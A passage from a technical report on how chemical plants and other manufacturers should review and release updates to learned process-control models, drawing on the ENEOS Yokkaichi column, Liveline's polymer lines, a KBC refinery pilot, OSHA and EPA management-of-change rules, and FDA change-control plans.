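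Speed is the main argument for automatic release, and how much it matters depends on the plant. In the earlier fouling example, the column's pressure rose by 0.05 bar a week, so it would rise by less than 0.004 bar during a half-day wait for the engineer. On a production line where a new batch of raw material changes the behaviour within minutes, the same wait could result in half a day of scrap.

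A model that learns while controlling the plant eliminates the wait for an update, but it leaves no fixed version to test. The weights an engineer examines one day will have changed by the next, and a failed sensor may have shaped the new ones. The engineer can approve only the learning method and the range in which the model may act. The Liaison Council's guidelines therefore call for plants to examine the effect of an unexpected deterioration in advance and to limit the operating range if necessary.

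The butane column's existing limits allow up to 12 t/h of steam and a feed temperature of up to 90 °C. Together, these maximums give a condenser load of $12+0.05\times 30=13.5$, but on the hot August afternoon the condenser could take only 11.2 at normal pressure. In those conditions, a model that had learned to run both at their maximums would overload the condenser without breaking either limit. The DCS would therefore have to limit the combined load as well.

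Vendors already sell products that learn continuously. An article in the 2026 catalysis issue of PTQ describes one from Imubit, whose controllers contain continuously learning process models and can optimise every few minutes. A buyer of such a product needs to know whether the learning changes the running controller at once or only produces a candidate update for later release.

### A butadiene column with rare updates

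Three deployments show how these arrangements work in practice. Nearly all public information about them comes from the software vendors or from coverage the vendors supported, so it is better evidence of how each arrangement is set up than of how well it performs.

One example is the column at ENEOS Materials' plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, which purifies butadiene for synthetic rubber. Operators there used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to hold the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026). Changes in the weather kept upsetting this balance, and conventional automation had not been able to maintain it. Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), a reinforcement learning algorithm that Yokogawa developed with the Nara Institute of Science and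 Technology, now adjusts the valves directly.

The project began in August 2020, when the plant still belonged to the chemical company JSR. The team built a plant simulator and trained FKDPP in it. Yokogawa (2022) lists the checks that followed. The engineers used past data to check whether the model was stable and how it behaved in situations where the plant had had problems. With live data, they also checked product quality and whether veteran operators were satisfied with the model's instructions. If the model's behaviour was hard to explain or the energy benefit was unclear, the team went back to training.

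For the next six months, operators reviewed the model's suggestions and, when they accepted one, typed it into the DCS. The model then controlled the valves directly for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Control Global reports no manual takeover and no off-specification product during that period, which included only winter weather.

Rule-based limits restricted the model throughout, and the plant kept its alarms and its interlocks, which automatically block unsafe operations. Operators could also switch the model off, but in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a manager recalls that several of them phoned him or her during the 35 days to ask whether they were allowed to. They were nervous because the model was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. A control structure diagram would show these operators above the model, but an operator who phones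 before pressing the switch has less authority than the diagram suggests, and the call takes time. The manager adds that operators now feel comfortable with the model, which probably means fewer unnecessary stops but could also make them slower to suspect a bad version.

Public accounts disagree about whether the model changed after the winter run. According to Yokogawa's customer story, a new version "with even higher stability" began running in April 2022, after a turnaround. Yokogawa's 2023 announcement instead lists as a benefit that the same model could remain in use after the plant was modified during that turnaround, and a Yokogawa vice president repeated this in Hydrocarbon Processing's *The Impact of AI on Industry*. Both accounts could be true if the engineers adjusted the model and still regarded it as the same one, or if the old model worked on the modified plant before the new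 one replaced it. The difference matters because adjusting a model is an update, and the winter run is direct evidence only about the version that ran that winter.

The Japanese government did publish an assessment of the original model. The Liaison Council's summary, from March 2021, gives the model's inputs and quality requirements, including a requirement that its outputs stay within the equipment's safe operating specifications. The engineers tested the model on a year of plant data. But the assessment covers the model as an adviser, with an operator judging each suggestion, and it came out ten months before the model took direct control. The Yokogawa vice president says the company verified the model with reference to the government's guidelines, but doesn't specify which version.

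Much less is public about the version of April 2022. Yokogawa's customer story mentions that the company took into account how the model had behaved in operation and data analyses that ENEOS Materials supplied. The companies' accounts don't include test results for this version, name who approved it, or mention a second period in which operators entered its suggestions by hand. The companies may well have done all of this without publishing it. Although another plant can copy how they introduced a model, it doesn't have the details it would need to copy how they replaced one.

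Who did what is clearer for the original trial. JSR evaluated safety and planned the safeguards, while Yokogawa built and maintained the model, so the people who judged the model had not made it. The trial also included one system to monitor the state of the process and another to measure the controller's effect, according to a case collection from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). The partners hoped eventually to have a separate AI program judge both in real time. Such a program could notice a bad update even if the operators had come to trust the model, as long as it didn't share the model's training data and blind spots.

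By 2026, FKDPP had controlled the column for more than four years, through regular shutdowns and maintenance, and an ENEOS Materials manager reported no problems related to the model. The plant's engineers have continued to refine it. In Yokogawa's customer story, they say they want to hold the level within about 2% of its target instead of 5%, and that they can go straight back to the current model if a new one doesn't work. Reverting to an earlier model is sensible only if the plant hasn't changed in the meantime, for example during a turnaround.

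Switching the model off also has a drawback, because it returns the two valves to operators who once adjusted them every 15 minutes but may not have done so for years. Kansai Electric Power, another company in the METI collection, relies on veterans' know-how to handle accidents at its power stations and fears that skills will decline as routine work is automated. To counter this, it writes the finer points of the job into its manuals as well as the steps. Regular practice at running the column by hand would probably help more.

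### Polymer lines that release their own models

Liveline Technologies automates almost the whole update process. Gu, Cook and colleagues (2026) describe its system in *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control*. The system has run on polymer production lines in car-parts factories since 2023. Each product has its own learned plant simulator and a control policy that learns in that simulator. The company manages more than 200 of these pairs on ten lines.

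An update passes through seven stages. The software collects sensor data and checks their quality. It trains several candidate simulators, tests them on past production runs held out of training, and keeps the best. It then trains several policies in that simulator with different reinforcement learning algorithms, tests them, and keeps the best. It sends this policy to the controller on the line. In the last stage, a program called the Conductor checks every pair of simulator and policy once a week and determines which pairs need retraining.

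The Conductor starts retraining when performance falls past a threshold, when equipment has changed, or when enough new data have accumulated. It also monitors drift statistics, including the population stability index. Products averaged 3.2 retraining cycles a quarter. Falling performance triggered 32% of the cycles, and changes to equipment or the process triggered 68%. This suggests that maintenance records may be at least as useful a trigger as drift statistics. But the Conductor checks weekly, so retraining can start late. If a crew replaces a worn part on Tuesday and the next check is the following Monday, the old policy may control the changed line for six days unless somebody switches it off.

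Seventy-eight percent of the retrained models passed their tests. If the average of 3.2 cycles per pair holds across 200 pairs, the software would start about 49 cycles a week and pass about 38 models. Most sites could not review that many one by one.

A new model goes into service only if it outperforms the current one overall and meets fixed minimum scores. A conventional controller always runs in parallel, using proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, the standard method in ordinary automation loops. It takes over if the policy is unavailable, if the policy's setpoints leave the permitted range, or if an operator overrides the policy. The line also returns to PID control when no candidate passes the tests. This avoids the problem on the butane column in a hot week, when rejecting every candidate leaves an equally doubtful old version running.

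PID control is a good fallback for these lines because it already works well there. Gu and colleagues measured uniformity with the process capability index,

$$C_{pk}=\min\left(\frac{U-\mu}{3\sigma},\ \frac{\mu-L}{3\sigma}\right),$$

where $L$ and $U$ are the lower and upper limits of the product specification, $\mu$ is the average output and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. A tube that should measure 10 mm, give or take 0.3 mm, scores 3.3 if the diameter averages 10 mm with a standard deviation of 0.03 mm. The learned policies scored 10% to 25% higher than well-tuned PID control. The paper's headline improvement of 28% to 45% is over a simulated line without either controller. At Yokkaichi, by contrast, the team chose the column because conventional control hadn't managed the task.

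### What the automatic tests measure

A program that makes the release decision can base it only on what its tests measure. Liveline, for example, chooses a simulator partly by its median squared error, which Gu and colleagues prefer because sensor data contain many outliers. But the median also hides errors that occur only in rare conditions. If the butane column's condenser were overloaded in 5% of the test hours, a simulator could be badly wrong about the pressure in all of them and its median error would hardly change.

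The data check has a similar problem. For each output, it compares the middle half of the recorded values with the specification range, and it rejects the data if the overlap is too small or too large. The purpose is to make sure that the data include values near the limits, from which a policy can learn where they are. If the output follows a normal distribution centred in the range, the middle half spans about $1.35\sigma$ and the range spans $6\sigma C_{pk}$, so the overlap is

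$$\eta\approx\frac{1.35\,\sigma}{6\,\sigma\,C_{pk}}\approx\frac{0.22}{C_{pk}} .$$

Better control therefore means a smaller overlap. Even the uncontrolled lines had an average $C_{pk}$ of 2.63, which puts the limits almost eight standard deviations from the mean, so there would be practically no data near them. A fixed minimum overlap may eventually reject data from the best-controlled lines, and data that pass may still contain nothing close to a limit. Data can also pass after outlier removal has deleted up to 80% of the samples. Gu and colleagues do recommend reviewing the thresholds regularly, so that the check doesn't silently reject good data as specifications change.

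The policies compete on a score in which higher is better:

$$S=0.3\,R+0.2\,C_{pk}-0.5\,|\Delta| .$$

$R$ is the policy's total reward, which is higher when the predicted outputs stay close to their targets and within the product specification. $\Delta$ is the average difference between the setpoints the policy suggests and those recorded in past production. Gu and colleagues call the last part of the score the operator-trust term. They searched for weights that matched operators' acceptance of policies at one factory, then kept those weights fixed.

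Two invented candidates show the effect, with $R$ and $|\Delta|$ scaled to run from 0 to 1:

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward $R$ | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| $C_{pk}$ | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Deviation from past setpoints | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Score without the penalty | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Score with the penalty | 0.71 | 0.82 |

Candidate A makes the more uniform product, but B ranks higher because it stays closer to what operators have done before. An extra 0.1 of deviation offsets a gain of 0.25 in $C_{pk}$.

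The score does not measure process hazards. The reward and $C_{pk}$ both concern product specifications. If a site used this score for the butane column, with purity as the output, a version that kept the cooling-water valve fully open all afternoon would lose no points for it. Staying close to operators' practice offers some indirect protection, because operators avoid settings they know to be dangerous. But that protection is weaker after a crew has plugged condenser tubes, when the old settings may be unsafe. As written, the formula also lets opposite deviations cancel, so a policy that runs 10 °C hotter than the operators half the time and 10 °C cooler the other half has an average deviation of zero.

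Gu and colleagues report no safety incidents attributed to the learned models, and the permitted ranges and the PID controller may be enough protection for a polymer line such as Liveline's. A plant with more serious process hazards would need to add tests for them, and it should reject any version that fails one of these tests, even if that version has a higher $C_{pk}$.

Gu and colleagues also disabled the penalty at one factory for six months. Operators overrode 23% of the policies that went into service, even though every one had met the thresholds for accuracy and $C_{pk}$. This is weak evidence because the evaluation covered only 15 policies. The 23% also can't be a simple proportion of them, since three overridden policies would be 20% and four would be 27%. Even if the result were three out of 15, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 4% and 48%. The paper gives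 no override rate for policies chosen with the penalty, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

It is also unclear whether the operators were right. If they overrode good policies because the settings looked strange, a penalty on unfamiliar settings prevents needless interruptions. If they had noticed something that the tests missed, it would be better to add it to the tests. The penalty reduces the number of overrides in both cases, so the site learns less from them. A site should therefore ask operators for their reasons before it adds the penalty.

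### Refinery simulators that recalibrate themselves

KBC's refinery pilot, where a poor health index starts a recalibration, falls between these two. *Next-gen digital twins* (Malik and Wicmandy, 2026) explains that the software identifies which parameters affect accuracy most and concentrates on those. It maintains plant simulators and the planning models that refineries use to decide what to produce. Neither moves valves or writes setpoints, so a bad recalibration reaches the equipment only after planners or engineers use the results to choose new operating targets. This leaves more time and more people to catch it.

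It is less clear who decides on a recalibration. In Malik and Wicmandy's account of the pilot, the software started recalibration by itself and only notified the engineers. KBC's (2024) brochure for the same product describes alerts that suggest actions, and recalibration "with just a few clicks", which sounds as if a person starts it. The product may allow both. This makes a large difference to the control structure, because an engineer who has to confirm a recalibration can prevent it, while one who is only notified has to respond afterwards. The site should record whether its engineers confirm recalibrations or are only notified of them, since "the engineer is informed" could describe either.

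Involving more people may also add less protection than it seems to. KBC promotes a single trusted version of each simulator for use across business units, which prevents departments from working with contradictory figures. But a planner and a process engineer who check each other's work may then both rely on the same faulty recalibration. Keeping the previous calibration available would let them compare its results with the new ones.

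### Who could stop a bad update

| Deployment | Before the update takes effect | Afterwards | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yokkaichi column | The plant owner's engineers, if they evaluate new versions as they did the first | Operators, with the off switch; interlocks at their limits | Operators have to run two valves by hand again |
| Liveline's polymer lines | The test program | Operators, by overriding; the PID controller, if setpoints leave their range | A bad setpoint inside the range triggers nothing |
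| Refinery pilot | An engineer, if the site requires confirmation | Planners and operators who question the new targets | They may all rely on the same simulator |
| Example butane column | The process engineer | Operators, by suspending the optimizer; the SIS at 5.0 bar | Only the engineer can restore the old version, and not at weekends |

All four arrangements let someone intervene after an update takes effect, so they differ mostly in what happens before. The polymer lines are the only case where updates routinely take effect without a person having looked at them. Operators there can still override a bad policy, but they would first have to notice it, and this could be hard because the penalty favours policies that look familiar.

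A site can automate some decisions more than others. On the butane column, a program could be allowed to reject any candidate and to suspend the optimizer, while the engineer still decides which candidates to promote. Wrongly promoting a candidate can overload the condenser, whereas wrongly rejecting one usually loses only a little yield. Because suspending the optimizer can also be unsafe, the program should warn the operators before suspending it, unless the pressure is already rising.

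For this column, having the engineer release updates is the better choice for now. Waiting for the engineer has almost no downside, and the training data contain too few hours with an overloaded condenser for anyone to trust an automatic test of that condition. Automatic release could become the better choice if the site put optimizers on twenty columns, or if months of test moves produced a plant simulator that predicted high pressure reliably.

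Sites can also change arrangement without deciding to. Suppose the process engineer goes on leave for three weeks, and a colleague sets the retraining job to promote any update that passes so that the column doesn't fall behind. This changes one software setting and leaves the weights, reward and limits as they were. But it also moves the release decision from a person to a program, which uses thresholds the data scientists chose assuming an engineer would look at the results.

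## Deciding which model updates need management-of-change review

Plants that handle dangerous chemicals already have a procedure for reviewing changes, such as a switch to automatic release, before they take effect. In the United States this procedure, management of change (MOC), dates from *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), an Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulation that aims to protect employees from chemical accidents. Its MOC paragraph doesn't mention software or learned models, so each site has to work out which model updates it covers.

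### What the US rule requires

Paragraph (l) of *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (29 CFR 1910.119, current text on eCFR) requires employers to manage changes through written procedures. The requirement applies to changes in a covered process's chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures, and to changes in the site's facilities that affect the process. Only replacements in kind are exempt. For all other changes, the site must settle five matters first. The table applies them to a proposed version of the column's optimizer that would read the cooling-water temperature from a new sensor.

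| Matter to settle | For the new input |
|---|---|
| Technical basis | The present version can't tell a hot afternoon from a cool one, so it underestimates the pressure |
| Effect on safety and health | How the column behaves in the plant simulator with fouled tubes and warm water; what the optimizer does if the sensor fails or reads zero |
| Changes to operating procedures | Operators suspend the optimizer if the sensor fails |
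| Time period | Permanent, or only until the next turnaround |
| Authorisation | Who signs, and which later changes need a new signature |

Before the changed part of the process starts up, the employer must inform and train its operators, as well as maintenance and contract workers whose tasks the change affects. A short session with each shift would probably be enough for the new sensor. This requirement seems harder to meet with weekly versions, because an operator returning from a two-week holiday would already be two versions behind.

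The employer must also update the operating procedures and the process safety information if the change makes them out of date. Process safety information is the site's written record of its chemicals, technology and equipment. It includes the safe upper and lower limits for variables such as temperature and pressure, the consequences of going outside them, and the piping and instrument diagrams.

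If a modification is significant enough to change this record, the site must carry out a pre-startup safety review. Before hazardous chemicals enter the process, the review confirms that the equipment matches its design, adequate procedures are in place, operators have completed their training and the modification has met the MOC requirements. The new sensor would require a review because it would appear on the instrument diagrams, but new weights normally would not, because they change nothing in the record. The review's timing also doesn't suit software, since the column is already full of butane when a new version takes over at 10:00 on a Monday. A sensible site would make the same checks before switching the version on.

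### Which plants fall under it

The OSHA rule applies to processes with at least a listed quantity of certain dangerous chemicals, or with 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) of highly flammable gas or liquid in one location. The butane column almost certainly qualifies. Ten tonnes of steam an hour boil up nearly 60 tonnes of hydrocarbons, so the column produces 4.5 tonnes of vapour in about five minutes. Connected vessels also count as a single process under the rule.

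Retail facilities, oil and gas drilling, and normally unoccupied remote sites are exempt from the rule. So are flammable liquids stored in unpressurised tanks and kept below their boiling point without refrigeration. Liveline's polymer lines are probably also outside the rule, unless they hold large quantities of listed chemicals. If they are outside it, Liveline's practice of letting software release its own models is not a precedent for plants that must review changes.

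The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a rule, 40 CFR 68.75, whose text in the eCFR is nearly word for word the same. It doesn't apply to every plant that EPA regulates for chemical accidents. EPA's *Prevention Program* (2017), a set of training slides, lists MOC among the requirements for "Program 3" processes but not for "Program 2" processes.

EPA has repeatedly revised the regulations surrounding the MOC section, 68.75, but has not changed the section itself. According to EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026), most of the requirements EPA added in 2017 never took effect, a 2019 rule rescinded or modified some of them, and a 2024 rule restored many. EPA now wants to undo much of the 2024 rule. The eCFR lists amendments to the neighbouring sections on hazard analysis, training and audits but none to 68.75, and the amendments proposed in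 EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) would not change it either. In August, the law firm Spencer Fane's summary, *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), gave late 2026 as the expected date for the final rule, but none seems to have appeared by early December.

The European Union's 2012 Seveso III directive requires operators of major-hazard sites to have procedures for planning modifications. Before a modification that could significantly affect major-accident hazards, they must review their safety documents and inform the authorities. The international standard IEC 61511, which governs the SIS, requires an analysis of how any proposed modification to the SIS would affect safety. Retraining an optimizer isn't an SIS modification, because the optimizer isn't part of the SIS. But the designers of an SIS make an assumption about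 how often the plant will need it, and an optimizer version that regularly brings the column close to 5.0 bar could make that assumption false.

### Whether retraining is a replacement in kind

If each new version of the optimizer counted as a replacement in kind, the site could retrain every week without MOC review. The OSHA rule defines a replacement in kind as "a replacement which satisfies the design specification". A pump's specification covers its flange size and the flow it must deliver against a given pressure, so a pump that fits the pipes but delivers twice the flow is not a replacement in kind.

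The column's optimizer has a specification too, but it covers little more than the interface. It lists the inputs, requires a pair of setpoints every five minutes, and sets the limits for steam and preheat. Every version the retraining job has produced satisfies it. A program that always set steam and preheat to their maximums would also satisfy it, even though that would overload the condenser on a hot afternoon.

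There is still a reasonable case for the exemption. A new version has the same inputs, limits and purpose as the old one. Operators change setpoints within the same limits every day without a review, and control engineers often treat retuning a loop as routine maintenance. The site's safe limits and operating procedures stay the same, so a reviewer would have nothing in them to update.

Reviewing every version could also do harm. Because each request takes three weeks, each version would enter service three weeks after its training, when newer ones were already waiting. If the condenser were fouling as fast as in the earlier example, the column's pressure would rise by 0.15 bar in that time, half the distance from normal to the alarm. People who receive fifty-two nearly identical requests a year will also probably stop reading them closely.

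However, the comparison with retuning offers limited reassurance, because retraining changes a loop's setpoint rather than how quickly the loop reaches it. Retuning isn't always harmless either, since slowing down this column's pressure loop was enough to set off the alarm once the optimizer took bigger steps. The comparison with operators is also limited. An operator who raises the steam makes one decision and can watch the result, while a new version replaces the rule that generates 2,016 pairs of setpoints a week. The version that the engineer promoted in August stayed within its limits, yet it raised the condenser's load from 10.7 to 12.6 in conditions that no MOC reviewer had considered.

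Official texts help only a little. The OSHA rule counts "controls" among the process equipment that a site must maintain, so it is hard to argue that control software falls entirely outside MOC. *Examples of Changes that Should Be Considered for Inclusion in the Scope*, a training handout written under an OSHA grant, lists "instrumentation, controls, interlocks and computerized systems", as well as anything that "feels" like a change but fits no other category. However, it doesn't mention retuning or retrained models, and it doesn't necessarily reflect OSHA's views.

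The better reading, then, is that a retrained version is not a replacement in kind unless the site has a specification for what the optimizer does as well as for what it connects to. One requirement could be that, over a fixed set of test conditions, the load on the condenser never exceeds the condenser's present capacity. Another could limit how far a version departs from the one that the reviewers last examined:

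$$D=\max_{c\in C}\,\bigl|L_{\text{new}}(c)-L_{\text{reviewed}}(c)\bigr| .$$

Here $C$ is the set of test conditions, which should include fouled tubes and warm water, and $L$ is the condenser load in t/h of steam, as before. If the specification limited $D$ to 0.5, the August version would have failed, since its load differed from its predecessor's by 1.9.

Comparing each new version with the reviewed version, rather than with last week's, catches small changes that add up. Suppose each week's version runs the preheat 1 °C hotter than the previous one on hot afternoons, which adds 0.05 to the load. Every version would pass a comparison with the one before it, but after 26 weeks the load would be 1.3 higher. A comparison with the reviewed version would show a change of more than 0.5 in the eleventh week. OSHA (2006) took a similar view of equipment in a letter to a consultant whose clients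 mostly ran ammonia refrigeration systems. It explained that the original design and design intent are the basis for later changes to a process, and that employers need this history, including all changes since, to judge a new one.

Whoever writes such a specification decides in advance which versions can skip an individual review, so the MOC reviewers should authorise it first.

### Who decides that a change is exempt

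Classifying an update as a replacement in kind is itself a control action, and it is unsafe if the update changes how the column behaves under load. On the example column, the process engineer is the obvious person to make this decision, but also has a production target to meet.

A decision that an update doesn't need MOC review may go unchecked. OSHA explained in the same letter that paragraph (l) doesn't require employers to document why a change was a replacement in kind. Other parts of the rule still require the site to keep information about replacement equipment, but if the site doesn't regard model weights as equipment, its safety records could omit the update entirely. OSHA also expects employers to audit a representative sample of their MOC reviews, but that sample won't include an update that skipped MOC.

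The site should therefore record these decisions even though it doesn't have to. The release program could log the version, the specification it met and the test results in a few seconds. Someone other than the process engineer should check more than a few of these decisions. If three of a year's 52 decisions were wrong, an auditor who picked ten at random would have only a 48% chance of finding any of them.

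### Official advice to keep refining models

By contrast, the December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology from CISA and its partners advises plants to continuously update and refine their models with new plant data, and to validate them in simulation before deployment. A site that followed this advice literally would change its models constantly, but the guidance doesn't specify which changes should go through MOC.

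The agencies' guidance mentions change management only in passing, as a way to keep people involved in decisions. When a model only makes recommendations, engineers can review them through the plant's existing change management process. That process then covers the model's proposals for the plant, not changes to the model itself. For programs that control equipment directly, the agencies advise caution because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They also suggest points at which a person can intervene when AI is updating control logic.

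The agencies may not have had optimizers in mind when they recommended continuous refinement. The benefits they list are better precision and fewer false positives and negatives, which measure how well a program detects faults. Retraining such a program changes which warnings people see, whereas a retrained optimizer changes how much heat goes into the column. Elsewhere, the agencies recommend testing a new AI system for its effects on safety, like any other new system in the plant.

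The guidance is voluntary and doesn't override legal obligations, so a plant that refines its models continuously can't cite it as a reason to skip a review that the MOC rule requires.

### When moving people is a change

A company can reorganise the people who retrain the model without changing the model, for example by moving the column's data scientists from the site to its headquarters. Fairfax (2009), who directed OSHA's enforcement programs, gave the agency's regional administrators a test for such cases in *Management of Organizational Change*. Under this test, a reorganisation needs MOC review if it changes, or could reasonably be expected to change, process chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures or facilities. In one example, a company cuts the number of operators, and those who remain may no longer be able to follow the existing procedures. In another, a smaller maintenance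 budget forces a plant to test its equipment less often.

By this test, the move needs no review if the data scientists keep doing the same work with the same information. But suppose the site's release procedure requires one of them to visit the maintenance office every Friday to find out what has happened to the condenser. Nobody can do that from headquarters, so either the procedure changes or people stop following it. In that case, the company should review the move before it happens, and the remedy may be as simple as assigning the maintenance planner to send the information.

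Outsourcing the team to the optimizer's vendor would be a stronger case for review, because Fairfax lists contracting out among the personnel changes that can require it if they directly affect a covered process. A budget cut that reduced retraining from weekly to quarterly would resemble the maintenance example if the site's procedures specify how often to retrain.

Fairfax exempts changes to corporate or administrative personnel whose duties don't relate to operations or maintenance. That exemption is hard to apply to the data scientists on this column, even if the company calls them office staff, because they choose the data and the reward for a program that writes setpoints all day. The memorandum doesn't discuss software teams or add to the types of change that the rule covers. It supports asking whether a change to the team needs review, but the answer depends on what the team does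 at each site.

The process engineer's three weeks of leave are a clearer case than the move to headquarters. The release procedure should be in writing, and if it is, the colleague who switches the retraining job to automatic promotion changes that procedure. So does a data scientist who lowers a test threshold. Neither action changes the running version, so a site that looks for changes only in the weights would miss both.

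### What reviewers need to know after they approve

In the column's control structure, the MOC reviewers are controllers whose action is to authorise updates. They can authorise an update when doing so is dangerous, for example when nobody has tested it with fouled tubes. They can refuse an update that the column needs, or approve it after the alarm has sounded, as in the earlier fouling example. They can also leave a temporary authorisation in force too long. The rule does address duration, by requiring the site to decide the necessary time period before making the change.

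Paragraph (l) doesn't provide for feedback. Everything it requires reviewers to consider comes before the change, and it doesn't require anyone to tell them how the change turned out. Their process model is the column as the change request described it. The rule requires the site to revalidate its hazard analysis at least every five years, but in that time a weekly retraining job could produce about 260 versions of the model.

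A site can easily add the missing feedback. When the reviewers authorise the version with the new sensor, they could record a prediction, for example that the cooling-water valve will be fully open for no more than ten hours in a hot week. The DCS already records the valve's position, so a program could send them the actual hours after the first week and again after the first hot spell. If the valve were fully open for 25 hours, they would know their reasons for approving the version no longer held, and they could ask operations management to order its suspension.

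Reviewers also need feedback on the conditions they attach to an approval. If they approved the new input provided that technicians calibrate the sensor every month, someone has to tell them when a calibration doesn't happen. Similarly, Fairfax says inspectors should consider a citation if an employer has carried out an MOC review in response to a hazard but hasn't taken the necessary safety actions in time.

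Reviewers also need the evidence from earlier reviews. According to OSHA, employers must keep MOC records about chemicals and equipment for the life of the process, but records about procedures only until the next revalidation of the hazard analysis. They can usually discard background material then too. A model's test report could easily count as background material, yet an engineer who wants to bring back an old version needs to know which test conditions it passed and what it assumed about the condenser. The site should keep the weights and the test report together for as long as anyone could put that version back into service.

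### Telling the data scientists about physical changes

The people who retrain the model also need to know when the process changes. CISA and its partners warn that alterations to a production process can affect a model's performance, and on Liveline's lines such changes triggered most of the retraining. But an MOC procedure that meets only the legal minimum may not inform these people. The law requires the employer to inform those who operate the process and the maintenance and contract workers whose tasks the change affects, which may not include a data scientist who works elsewhere on the site.

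Suppose the site installs a larger condenser in March. The reviewers approve it, the operators attend their training and the instrument diagrams are up to date. On Sunday night, the retraining job trains a new version of the model on 90 days of data from the old condenser, and later versions will train on a mix of data from both condensers until June. This may only waste some of the new condenser's capacity, but if the new condenser were smaller, training on the old one's data could lead the optimizer to overload it.

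An extra question on the MOC form would catch this by asking whether the change affects anything that a learned optimizer reads, sets or has learned from. If it does, the reviewers should require the data scientists to respond before start-up. The data scientists have to decide whether the running version can stay in service, and give the retraining job the date before which data no longer describe the column. If they can't tell whether the running version is still suitable, the optimizer stays off until they have tested it against the new condenser in the plant simulator.

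The form only helps with changes that go through MOC, and some of the most important ones don't. Replacing a thermometer with another of the same type is clearly a replacement in kind, even if the new one reads a degree higher. Cleaning the condenser tubes restores the equipment to its design condition, so the site has no change to review, but both jobs are changes for the optimizer. Maintenance work orders should therefore trigger the notice to the data scientists, as MOC forms do, at least for the condenser and every instrument that the optimizer reads.

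The link works best if each request for a model change also lists the physical facts the new version relies on, such as "all condenser tubes in use", and the equipment they concern. A maintenance planner who opens a work order to plug six tubes would then see, before the crew starts work, that the running version depends on those tubes being in use.

### Five updates to the example column

The column doesn't yet have a specification that describes its optimizer's behaviour. On that basis, five updates would come out as follows.

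| Update | MOC review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's retraining, with the same inputs, reward and limits | Yes, for now | The version may respond differently in hot weather, and the present specification can't rule that out |
| A new input from a cooling-water temperature sensor | Yes, and a pre-startup review | The site adds equipment, changes its instrument diagrams and gives the optimizer a new way to fail |
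| A lower price for waste heat in the reward | Yes | Every later version will tend to preheat the feed more, which loads the condenser |
| A vendor's security patch, with the same weights and input scaling | No, if a replay gives identical setpoints | The patched program does what the old one did |
| A return to the version that ran until last month | Only if the plant has changed since | The earlier authorisation assumed the plant as it was then |

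Sunday's retraining is the most debatable of these, and a site that classified it as routine could point out that no clear ruling exists. Until the column has a better specification, the safest compromise is to keep retraining every week but deploy only a few versions a year, each with its own review. The data scientists would still learn each week whether a newer version predicts the column's behavior better.

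For the security patch, the data scientists can run the old and patched programs on the last 90 days of recorded inputs and compare the 25,920 pairs of setpoints. Identical results would be good evidence that the patch is a replacement in kind. Installing it could still be unsafe at some times, because the restart may write default setpoints while a cooling-water pump is out of service. The site's other constraints on releases therefore still apply, even if the patch is exempt from MOC review.

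Even a return to last month's version, which the reviewers have already approved, needs another review if the column has changed since that approval, for example because a crew has plugged condenser tubes. The operators can suspend the optimizer during the review.

Lowering the steam and preheat limits when the condenser fouls is harder to classify. The control engineers may need to do it the same day, but the rule requires the site to settle the five matters before any change. The rule also requires operating procedures to include the steps for correcting or avoiding a deviation from operating limits. The reviewers could approve "lower both limits when the time left before the alarm is too short" as one of those steps, with a check on the product analyser to keep butane out of the pentane. The engineers would then be following an existing procedure when they lower the limits, rather than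 changing one.

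## Approving a range of model updates in advance

A careful review of every new version soon takes more time than reviewers have. Liveline, whose software updates the models on its polymer lines without asking anyone, shows how large the workload can get. Gu and colleagues report 3.2 retraining cycles per product per quarter, with 78% of the retrained models passing their tests. If that rate applies to each of the company's 200 pairs of simulator and policy, then

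$$200\times 3.2\times 0.78\approx 500$$

updates a quarter would need a release decision, or about eight per working day. But the rate is per product, and the paper's example of a plant with 200 pairs has only 20 products, made on ten lines. If all the pairs for one product share the 3.2 cycles, the total is about 50 a quarter, or four a week. The paper's wording allows either reading.

At eight updates a day, one full-time reviewer would have an hour for each. That is enough to read a test report and look up recent maintenance, but not to repeat the training, which takes two to four hours of computing for one pair. At four updates a week, the reviewer would have about ten hours for each, enough to replay the worst test runs and ask the operators what they have noticed. If each review took three weeks, as on the butane column, about 115 requests would be open at any time at the higher rate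 and 12 at the lower.

The column accounts for only 13 versions a quarter, so its reviewers could probably find time to review them, but the three-week delay is still a problem. Successive versions differ only in their weights. The reviewers could therefore examine the inputs, reward and tests once, decide how far new weights may change the column's behaviour, and let any version within that range go straight to the process engineer.

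### Medical devices with planned updates

The United States already allows this for medical devices. A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A December 2022 law exempts changes that follow a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device.

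The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan for a device that uses AI have three parts. A description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. A modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate the result and deliver the update, with acceptance criteria fixed beforehand. An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) stresses that the exemption from a new marketing submission holds only if the manufacturer makes the changes exactly as the plan prescribes.

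The FDA first issued this guidance in final form on 4 December 2024 and reissued it on 18 August 2025 (Yoo, 2025, *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*). The 2025 version keeps the three parts. The guidance is advice, while the exemption is law, and both apply only to medical devices. One example plan in the 2024 version is for software that deals with ventilator settings, which is about the closest that version comes to a plant optimizer.

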